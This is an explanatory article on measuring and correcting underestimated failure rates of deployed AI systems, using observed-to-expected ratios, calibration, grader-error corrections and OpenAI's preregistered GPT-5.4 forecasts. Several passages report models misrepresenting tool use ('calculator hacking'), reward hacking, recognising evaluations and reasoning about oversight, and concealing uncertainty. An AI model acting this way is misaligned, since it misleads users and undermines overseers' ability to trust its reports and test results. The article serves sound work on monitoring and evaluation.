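# Detecting and Correcting Underestimated Failure Rates in Deployed AI Systems

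## What it means for a failure rate to be underestimated

A failure rate is the number of times a system fails divided by the number of times it could have failed. Before an AI system goes into use, its developers and operators publish a failure rate or imply one, as when a company releases a model because its tests turned up few bad answers. If the system then fails more often than the stated or implied rate, that rate was an underestimate. Much of the vocabulary for checking predicted rates against outcomes comes from medicine, where the practice is older and more developed than in AI. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release, drawing on three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

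Suppose a developer predicts that an assistant will fail once in 1,000 uses. People use it 10,000 times and it fails 18 times. The prediction implied 10 failures, so the assistant failed 1.8 times as often as predicted.

Each of those uses is an *exposure*, one occasion on which the system could fail. For a chatbot the exposure might be an assistant turn (a single reply), for a coding agent a completed task, for a self-driving car a mile driven. The *predicted failure rate* is the number of failures per exposure that the developer stated before the outcomes were known, here 1 in 1,000. Multiplying it by the exposures gives the *expected count*, 10. The *observed failure rate* is 18 in 10,000, with the qualification that it is the number a stated counting procedure found, which may differ from the number that occurred. Dividing the failures counted by the failures expected gives the *observed-to-expected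 ratio*, or O/E:

O/E = 18 ÷ (0.001 × 10,000) = 1.8

If the ratio of observed to predicted failures is above 1, the prediction was too low, and if it is below 1, the prediction was too high. Public health agencies use the same kind of ratio. CDC's *The NHSN Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)* (2021) describes dividing the number of infections that hospitals report by the number predicted from a standard population, adjusted for known risk factors. It compares the result to the standardized mortality ratio, the equivalent measure for deaths.

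### One rate, or a probability for every case

The developer in the example gave one rate for all uses. Other systems attach a failure probability to each task, and the expected count is the sum of those probabilities. If four tasks have failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.20, the expected count is 0.28, and a hundred tasks in the same mix should produce 7 failures. A single overall rate is the special case in which every task has the same probability. If harder tasks arrive, per-task probabilities raise the expected count but a single rate does not, so the single rate's O/E goes up.

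*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women whose data were not used to build the model, 434 had a malignant tumour. The ratio of observed to expected malignancies (O/E) was 1.23, so the model's probabilities must have added up to only about 353.

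Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of it in *Calibration*. The lowest compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, which is all that a single O/E can do. The second also checks whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. At the third level, 10 in every 100 cases given a 10% risk should have the event. The fourth requires this for every combination of characteristics, which the paper calls utopian.

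An overall O/E near 1 can therefore hide large errors in individual categories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's forecasts of how often its model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 categories. The forecasts came from deployment simulation, in which the new model answers conversations sampled from an earlier model's real use. The predicted rates add up to about 1,222 incidents per 100,000 assistant turns and the observed rates to about 1,444, an O/E of roughly 1.2. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, an O/E of about 21. For replies that conceal uncertainty, the forecast was too high, with 339.0 predicted and 246.8 observed.

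### Chance and bias

When 10 failures are expected, the observed count will seldom be exactly 10. If failures occur independently, the count typically differs from the expected number by about the square root of that number, here about 3, so 7 or 13 failures would be unsurprising. A count of 18 is more than twice that far from 10. The ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E) isn't enough to rule out chance, because it doesn't reflect the amount of data. At a predicted rate of 1 failure per 1,000 uses, two failures in 1,000 uses give an O/E of 2, yet a correct prediction would produce two or more failures in about one in four such batches. With 180 failures in 100,000 uses, the O/E is 1.8, the same as for 18 failures when 10 are expected, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. Formal tests calculate how probable a count at least this high would be if the prediction were correct.

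Underestimation is *systematic* when the O/E stays above 1 across periods, categories or releases by more than chance explains. Two of OpenAI's categories show the contrast. Predicted and observed incidents are per 100,000 turns, with the O/E in brackets.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 38.6, 70.4 (1.8) | 29.2, 56.0 (1.9) | 36.5, 63.4 (1.7) |
| Hate | 20.2, 38.0 (1.9) | 27.6, 17.8 (0.6) | 25.1, 39.0 (1.6) |

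The harassment forecasts were too low by nearly the same factor three times running, on samples of roughly 200,000 conversations for each of the first two models and 700,000 for the third. Someone preparing a fourth forecast would have good reason to distrust the raw figure. The hate forecasts missed by similar amounts, but not always in the same direction. (The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures come from retrospective analyses, which makes them weaker evidence than forecasts fixed in advance.)

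The same contrast appears between countries in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, which tested COVID-19 risk models in low- and middle-income countries. One model underestimated the number of events in every country, with a pooled observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 4.36. Another had a pooled O/E of 1.32, but the expected range for a new country was 0.35 to 4.99, so a hospital adopting it could not have known whether it would underestimate or overestimate events.

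### Why accuracy and good ranking give no protection

Accuracy, the share of cases a predictive system gets right, is nearly useless for judging predictions of rare failures, though people often rely on it. A program that predicted "no failure" for each of the 10,000 uses in the opening example would be right 99.82% of the time, but its expected count of failures would be zero.

Researchers in clinical prediction more often report *discrimination*, which is the ability to give higher risks to cases that have the event than to those that don't. The usual measure, called the AUROC or C statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. But the measure depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing every ADNEX probability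 by 100 would raise the O/E from 1.23 to 123. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly had cancer.

A claim that a model underestimates risk has to specify the outcome and the time span, since the same model can err in both directions. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls* (Archer, Koshiaris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of a patient's risk of being admitted to hospital or dying because of a fall, which was tested on 3.8 million patients in England. Over ten years, its C statistic was 0.833 and its ratio of observed to expected falls (O/E) was 1.84, meaning it predicted too few falls. Over one year, the O/E was 0.16, meaning it predicted about six times as many falls as occurred.

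Archer and colleagues argue that their model may still be useful because, around a 10% risk threshold, decisions based on it did better than treating all patients alike. That seems fair when the purpose is to decide whom to look at first. It fails when someone needs the actual rate, to decide whether it is low enough for release or how many staff to hire to handle complaints. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, describe two British heart-risk models with nearly identical discrimination, 0.771 and 0.776. At a 20% risk threshold, the first, which was well calibrated, would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The second, which ranked men slightly better but overestimated their risk, would have selected 206.

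### Where underestimates come from

A model's average prediction normally matches the event rate in the population that supplied its training data, so the developer's own checks tend to look fine. Its predictions can still be too low in other populations. The calibration intercept measures this error; it is 0 when predictions are right on average and positive when they are too low. In *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, a study of patients after aortic repair, the intercept was 0.005 at the first hospital and 1.633 at a second. The likely reasons include differences in discharge policies and referral patterns. Any difference between the cases used to make an estimate and the cases met in use is called *distribution shift*.

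AI safety tests often have such a shift built in, because their designers write the prompts by hand or pick ones likely to cause trouble. The resulting failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, and it can be too low even when the prompts are hard. On OpenAI's set of prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers in the category of non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used the relationship between such scores and observed rates in previous releases to predict a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 11.4. Tests are also easy to recognise. An AI model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9% of test transcripts in every group as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better in tests, the rate measured there will be too low. Using real conversations does not remove the problem if the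 simulated environment differs from the live product. Most of the error on calculator hacking came from such differences rather than from a change in what users asked.

The error may also come from the *grader*, the person, program or AI model that labels each output as a failure or not. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-failures it leaves unflagged. If 20 of 10,000 test outputs are failures and the grader has a sensitivity of 50%, the developer will predict 10. If the same grader counts failures after release, O/E will be near 1, and the error will stay hidden until someone counts more accurately. A similar problem may explain the falls model's results. Patients in its two databases had similar predictor values, but 3.5% had a recorded fall in the first and 5.4% in the second. Archer and colleagues suspect that the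 outcomes themselves differed or that the two databases recorded or coded them differently.

When failures are rare, estimates from small samples can be right on average but too low most of the time. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. About nine in ten such simulations would contain no failures, and the rest would suggest a rate at least ten times too high.

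A prediction can also start out right and go wrong later. *Drift* is a gradual change in the inputs or in the failure rate. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) cites EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, whose predicted mortality came to be more than double the observed figure as patients and surgical practice changed. Drift made that score overestimate risk, but it can also cause underestimates. A *regime change* is an abrupt change after which earlier outcomes no longer describe the current failure rate. For example, an assistant that could only write text and is then allowed to send payments can fail in new ways that its earlier record doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to step-changes in what a model can do.

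Finally, nobody can predict a rate for a type of failure that nobody has listed, so its expected count is in effect zero. Calculator hacking was one such type when it first appeared, with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, though they consider one fairly common behaviour limited evidence for such audits. Their search for new failure types in GPT-5.4's real traffic could rule out only those occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming the audit notices any type that appears at least ten times.

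Several of these causes can operate together and offset one another. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, errors from the simulated environment and errors from the changed mix of conversations sometimes partly cancelled.

### The order of work

A check that can detect an underestimate and repair it runs in this order:

1. Record the prediction before the outcomes are known, along with the exposure, the definition of a failure and the counting procedure.
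2. Count the failures and the exposures by that procedure, and find out how many failures the grader misses.
3. Test whether the excess over the expected count is more than chance would produce.
4. Monitor the comparison as new outcomes arrive, allowing for the fact that repeated looks raise the odds of a false alarm.
5. Find the cause.
6. Recalibrate, which means adjusting the predicted rates or probabilities so that they match observed outcomes.
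7. Check the corrected prediction on outcomes that played no part in the correction.

Skipping the fifth step can leave the corrected prediction too low. Suppose the developer in the opening example raises the prediction from 1 to 1.8 failures per 1,000 uses, but the first 5,000 uses produced 5 failures and the last 5,000, after the assistant gained a new tool, produced 13. The original prediction was right until the assistant gained the tool, and the current rate is about 2.6 per 1,000, which is higher than the corrected figure.

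## Recording a prediction that outcomes can contradict

A developer who predicts "about one failure in 1,000 uses" could explain away 18 failures in 10,000 by saying that some weren't really failures, that the early users were unusual, or that the first week was a bad one. Any of these may be true, but if the developer decides so after seeing the count, nobody can tell whether the explanation is sound or just an excuse. The developer can prevent this by writing down in advance everything that goes into the ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E), in enough detail for a stranger to compute it. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan similarly suggested that developers predict the results of safety tests before running them, as a check on how well they understand the model.

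OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, which Williams and colleagues describe, is a usable pattern for such a record.

| What to fix | In the GPT-5.4 forecast |
|---|---|
| Failure | 20 categories of misbehaviour, each with its own written grading instructions |
| Exposure | One assistant turn |
| Population | ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models; no Temporary Chats, staff, Enterprise, API or Codex traffic, and no conversations with attached files |
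| Time window | Day 7 to day 21 after release |
| Grader | GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, labelling only the last assistant turn |
| Predicted rate | One number per category |
| Scoring rule | Binomial log-likelihood, averaged over categories |

The population matters because a forecast can be right about ChatGPT while the same model fails far more often in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and these outcome data would not reveal it. The dates matter because a developer free to choose the two weeks afterwards could often get the result it wanted. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those periods, which complicates the comparison.

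OpenAI registered a single number per category. A range would be better, because a rate estimated from a sample has sampling error. If the developer in the example got "1 in 1,000" by finding 10 failures in 10,000 test uses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, and the later observed rate of 1.8 per 1,000 is at its edge. If the same figure came from 1,000 failures in a million test uses, the interval is roughly 0.94 to 1.06 per 1,000, and the observed rate is well outside it. Neither interval accounts for differences between testing and use, which can cause more error than sampling does.

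### The denominator

Suppose that in one month 4,000 people hold 20,000 conversations with an assistant, which produces 100,000 replies. Fifty of the replies are failures. Some conversations contain more than one failure, and some people have more than one conversation with a failure in it.

| Exposure | Total | With at least one failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
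| Conversation | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| User, over the month | 4,000 | 25 | 0.625% (1 in 160) |

All three rates are correct, but a developer who predicted 0.05% per turn and compared it with failures per conversation would report an O/E of 4 even though the prediction was exactly right. A developer who predicted a rate per conversation and counted failures per turn would miss a real fourfold excess.

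Multiplying doesn't reliably convert one failure rate to another. At five turns per conversation, multiplying a 0.05% per-turn rate gives 0.25% per conversation, but the true rate is lower because failures cluster in the same conversations. The conversion also depends on conversation length. If conversations grew to ten turns and the per-turn rate stayed the same, the per-conversation rate would roughly double. The per-user rate also depends on the period measured, because more people would encounter at least one failure in a year than in a month.

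Williams and colleagues count exposures in assistant turns and grade one turn from each sampled conversation. Their 700,000 conversations supply about 700,000 exposures, but readers can't tell from the results how many whole conversations contained a failure. Turns are a sensible unit for chat, where each reply can fail, but less so for coding agents, where one piece of work can involve hundreds of tool calls. Whatever unit the prediction uses, logging turns, conversations and users together takes little effort and lets someone compute the other rates later without guessing.

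### Rates from test suites

The most familiar source of a predicted rate is a test suite, a fixed set of prompts or tasks. Its raw score seldom predicts a rate in real use. For example, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of those on harassment. In real use, the harassment rate was 63.4 per 100,000 turns, about 330 times lower.

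A developer can try to convert the score. For each category, Williams and colleagues took the test score *x* and the rate in use *q* for three earlier models and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log *q* = α log *x* + β

Putting the new model's score into the equation gives a predicted rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line with two free parameters, and the approach assumes that test scores and real rates move together, which isn't always true. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe responses to violent-wrongdoing test prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

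Test suites are also easy to recognise. GPT-5.2, the detector used to tell test transcripts from real conversations, relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file named "solution.py". It occasionally mistook real conversations for tests, mostly when people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers, so Williams and colleagues had monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning as it worked. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.20% of samples from alignment tests for scheming, 26.80% from alignment tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), and 0.018% from real traffic. "Metagaming", meaning reasoning about the oversight process, appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and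 0.12% of real traffic. Tests of coding and mathematical ability produced no explicit awareness of being evaluated, though the detector still classified them as tests.

The monitors also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments. This is a reason to distrust a low failure rate from a recognisable test, but it doesn't show how much to raise the estimate. Monitors can read only what the model writes down, so they may miss some cases where it recognises a test.

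### Rates from deployment simulation

Deployment simulation replaces the test prompts with real conversations. While GPT-5.2 was in service, OpenAI used its conversations to predict how GPT-5.4 would behave. It removed identifying information, chose user messages at random, and kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*). GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply in an environment built to resemble the live product.

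The simulation generates only one new reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to that reply or how problems might build up over several of the new model's turns. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

An automated audit then searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The team adds any important ones to its categories and freezes a grader prompt for each category. The predicted rate for a category is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags.

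After release, the team runs the same frozen graders on the new model's real conversations, so that the predicted and observed rates are comparable. It then checks whether the audit missed an important type of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

A further run, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own real conversations, helps locate errors. The mix of conversations in this run matches the real one, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates must come from chance or the simulated environment.

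The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model uses tools. A coding agent reads and changes files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, and OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems without risking the harms it is trying to predict. It therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. In an experiment on about 120,000 records of employees using Codex, the second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; guessing would give 50%. This test doesn't measure whether the simulation reproduces failure rates, but when GPT-5.4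 re-ran its own internal traffic, the misalignment rates were also close to the real ones.

How much history to sample is still an open question. OpenAI used long windows, which cover more kinds of conversation and smooth out seasonal changes. Williams and colleagues later suspected that the most recent traffic would have given better predictions, because rates changed so much from week to week.

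Simulation has its clearest advantage over test suites on evaluation awareness. The rates of explicit awareness and metagaming in simulated conversations were both within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. Its advantage in predicting failures is less consistent. Simulation correctly predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, whereas the test suite predicted a rise. Both methods predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

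#### Simulation with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have access to a developer's private conversations. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to release their transcripts and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models respond to 100,000 WildChat prefixes. The rates predicted from these responses were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from recent private conversations.

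*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Old conversations could still bring out new failures, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which appeared at a rate similar to that in real use. Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair for data two or three years out of date. But the range containing 95% of predictions ran from about one-eleventh of the observed rate to about 11 times it. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too coarse to tell an O/E of 1 from an O/E of 2.

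The method did worst on failures involving agents and tools, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times those in the rest. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, including these six, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Outsiders also can't normally see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

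### Rates from the model's own predictions

A developer can also ask the system how likely it is to succeed at each task. In recent experiments, the expected number of failures calculated from these estimates was much too low.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before work began, partway through, or after reading the finished code. In one variant, the researchers told the agent reviewing the finished code to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table converts the paper's success rates to failure rates.

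| Model | Actual failures | Predicted before starting | Predicted on review | Predicted after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 1% | 23% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 36% | 39% | 53% |

With ordinary review, GPT failed 2.4 times as often as it predicted, Gemini 3.4 times and Claude 1.9 times. Before starting, Gemini gave estimates that implied one failure in 100 tasks, but 78 occurred. Although hunting for bugs improved every model's predictions, they were all still too low.

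The estimates also did little to separate good work from bad. On ordinary review, their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Kaddour and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. GPT's reviews scored 0.40. Giving every task a 35% chance of success without looking at the code would have scored 0.23, though this requires already knowing the base rate.

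*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had found the same bias in a wider range of models. In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it, and every model predicted more successes than it achieved. In the second, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar if it succeeded at a contract it accepted and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. After eight contracts, when they could see their earlier results, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did learn to turn down more contracts, and their profits rose.

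The evidence conflicts on whether estimates improve as the work proceeds. In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, on 499 longer coding tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's tasks. Three-quarters of the way through, the predicted success rate was 17%, below the actual rate of 27%. Kaddour and colleagues used a different Claude model and had a separate agent make the estimates, and either difference might explain the conflict. In both experiments, the change in confidence did little to distinguish the tasks that would fail from those that would succeed. For Opus, confidence dropped almost equally in successes and failures.

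*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the most recent results, on tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line. Each model predicted its success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points, because the models' predictions fell by less than their performance did. An operator who moves a system to harder work can expect the same of its predictions.

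All these experiments use tasks with a clear pass or fail, mostly in programming, and overconfidence may differ where success is a matter of judgement. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on the short tasks shrank across successive Claude models, but they found no such trend for GPT or Llama models. For now, a system's stated probability is a bad forecast on its own, but it is worth logging for each task because operators can later use the outcomes to work out how to adjust it.

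### The scoring rule

A scoring rule turns a prediction and an outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasts without arguing about which misses count. For a predicted rate *p*, with *K* failures in *N* exposures, Williams and colleagues use the binomial negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

This score is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the actual count, so lower is better. The rule is *proper*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the rate they believe.

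If 10,000 uses produce 18 failures, a prediction of 1.8 per 1,000 gets the lowest possible score, 131.7. The developer's prediction of 1 per 1,000 scores 134.3. A prediction of 1 per 100,000 scores 207.3, and a prediction of zero scores infinity because it assigns zero probability to failures that occurred. A forecaster who saw no failures in testing therefore needs a prediction above zero. Williams and colleagues get one with Jeffreys smoothing, which adds 0.5 to the number of failures and 1 to the number of exposures, so zero failures in 100,000 exposures gives a prediction of about 0.5 per 100,000.

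The rule heavily penalizes near-zero predictions when failures occur, but it doesn't always penalize underestimates more than overestimates. The developer's prediction was too low by a factor of 1.8 and scored 134.3. A prediction too high by the same factor, 3.24 per 1,000, scores 135.6, which is worse. Someone who cares mainly about underestimation should report O/E alongside the score.

It also gives common failures much more weight. The penalty for predicting half the true rate is about 100 times as large in a category with 2,000 failures as in one with 20, even if the 20 are far more serious. For their descriptive results, Williams and colleagues use the factor by which a prediction is too high or too low, which treats the two categories alike. This factor is easier to understand, but it doesn't account for how noisy a ratio of small counts can be.

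### How OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecast

Recording a prediction and its method of analysis publicly is called *preregistration*. OpenAI filed the first version of its preregistration for GPT-5.4 on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026. Williams and colleagues say this was before the model's release, but the measurement window of 12 to 26 March implies a release on 5 March. A time-zone difference may explain the one-day discrepancy, so it is useful to record the hour of both the filing and the release.

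The registration contained three hypotheses. The first was that deployment simulation would score better than assuming each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The second was that it would score better than the converted Challenging Prompts scores in the nine categories that had them. The third was that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above the audit's detection limit of about 3 per 100,000. In setting that limit, the team allowed a 5% overall risk of missing any of up to ten new types, or 0.5% for each. A type occurring at 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 exposures, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than the ten times the audit needs.

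After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues made their simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April. They left the categories, the window, the hypotheses, the scoring rule and the statistical tests unchanged. None of them looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They therefore call the new predictions "outcome-blinded" and acknowledge that they were not made entirely before deployment.

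The team made two corrections after seeing the outcomes. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts predictions worse than they should have been. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. Both mistakes made deployment simulation look better by comparison.

The table gives the p-value at each stage, the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if neither method were better.

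| Version | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Fabricated facts is the most common of the 20 categories, so it strongly influences the average score. Recomputing that score from the published rates shows that the one mistyped number accounts for the whole shift in the first column between April and the final version.

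Only the March row is strictly a forecast, and it supports neither hypothesis at the usual 5% level. The April row still has some value, because the team could not have tuned its predictions to counts it had not seen. But the model had been in public use for more than six weeks by then, and team members might have heard about it in other ways. Williams and colleagues don't treat the final result against Challenging Prompts as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. Readers can make these distinctions only because the researchers published every version with its date and errors.

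### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires providers to base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission must issue guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Article 72 does not require providers to state a predicted failure rate, so unless the template adds this requirement, a provider could comply without recording anything that outcomes could contradict. The duty's starting date is debatable. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I,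 but Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as applying to some Annex I products from 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, so the duty probably has little practical force before the later dates. Even then, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

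## Counting the failures that occur

The observed failure rate is also an estimate, because graders make mistakes. If the grader had caught only 10 of the 18 failures in the opening example, the ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E) would be 1 instead of 1.8, and the forecast would look accurate even though it was too low.

Finding out how many failures are missing requires *ground truth*, which is reliable knowledge of which outputs were failures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the NIST review also known as AI 800-4, lists the lack of good ground truth data as a barrier to checking whether a deployed system still works. It quotes researchers who describe ground truth labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Without these labels, evaluators often have no reliable way to decide whether a language model's output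 is correct. The review doesn't measure how serious the problem is or settle on a method for dealing with it. Medical statisticians have long had methods for part of this problem, because diagnostic tests also make mistakes.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader flags some of the true failures, in proportion to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags some of the non-failures, in proportion to 1 minus its specificity. The share of outputs it flags is therefore:

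flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.9995 flags 300 of 100,000 outputs. The true rate is 0.0025 ÷ 0.5995, or about 417 failures per 100,000. About 250 of the flags are correct, about 50 are false alarms, and the grader misses about 167 failures. If the specificity is 0.998 instead, the true rate is 0.001 ÷ 0.598, or about 167 per 100,000, and about 200 of the 300 flags are false alarms.

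If the developer had predicted 200 failures per 100,000, the uncorrected O/E would be 1.5. The corrected O/E would be 2.1 with the first specificity and 0.84 with the second. The same 300 flags could mean that the prediction was less than half the true rate or that it was somewhat too high.

A difference of 0.15 percentage points in specificity has a large effect because it applies to more than 99,000 non-failures. Sensitivity applies only to the few hundred failures, so it matters much less. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 in the first case would lower the corrected rate only from 417 to 313. At a specificity of 0.997, false alarms would account for all 300 flags and the corrected rate would be zero. Any lower specificity gives a negative rate, which usually means that the specificity figure is wrong for this traffic.

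Pinterest encounters this problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the measured rate is 90% higher than the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. It also treats any sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the flagged items that contribute most to it.

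Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's disagreement with human labels becomes large enough to look like a real trend. That is reasonable for following a trend, but someone checking a predicted rate needs the correction sooner, because a grader with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 0.60 still misses 40% of the failures.

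### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

Nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. People estimate them by labelling a sample of outputs, called a calibration set, and comparing their labels with the grader's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is:

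√[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here *f* is the flagged share among *n* graded outputs, *r* is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₀ non-failures and *m*₁ failures. In the first case, the 95% interval around 417 per 100,000 would run from about 360 to 470 if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, and from about 300 to 530 if they were estimated from 10,000 labelled non-failures and 100 labelled failures.

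Smaller calibration sets can leave the corrected rate very uncertain. Suppose people label only 2,000 non-failures and find one false alarm. The best estimate of specificity is still 0.9995, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.9972 to 0.99999. This uncertainty alone allows a corrected rate from about 40 to 500 per 100,000.

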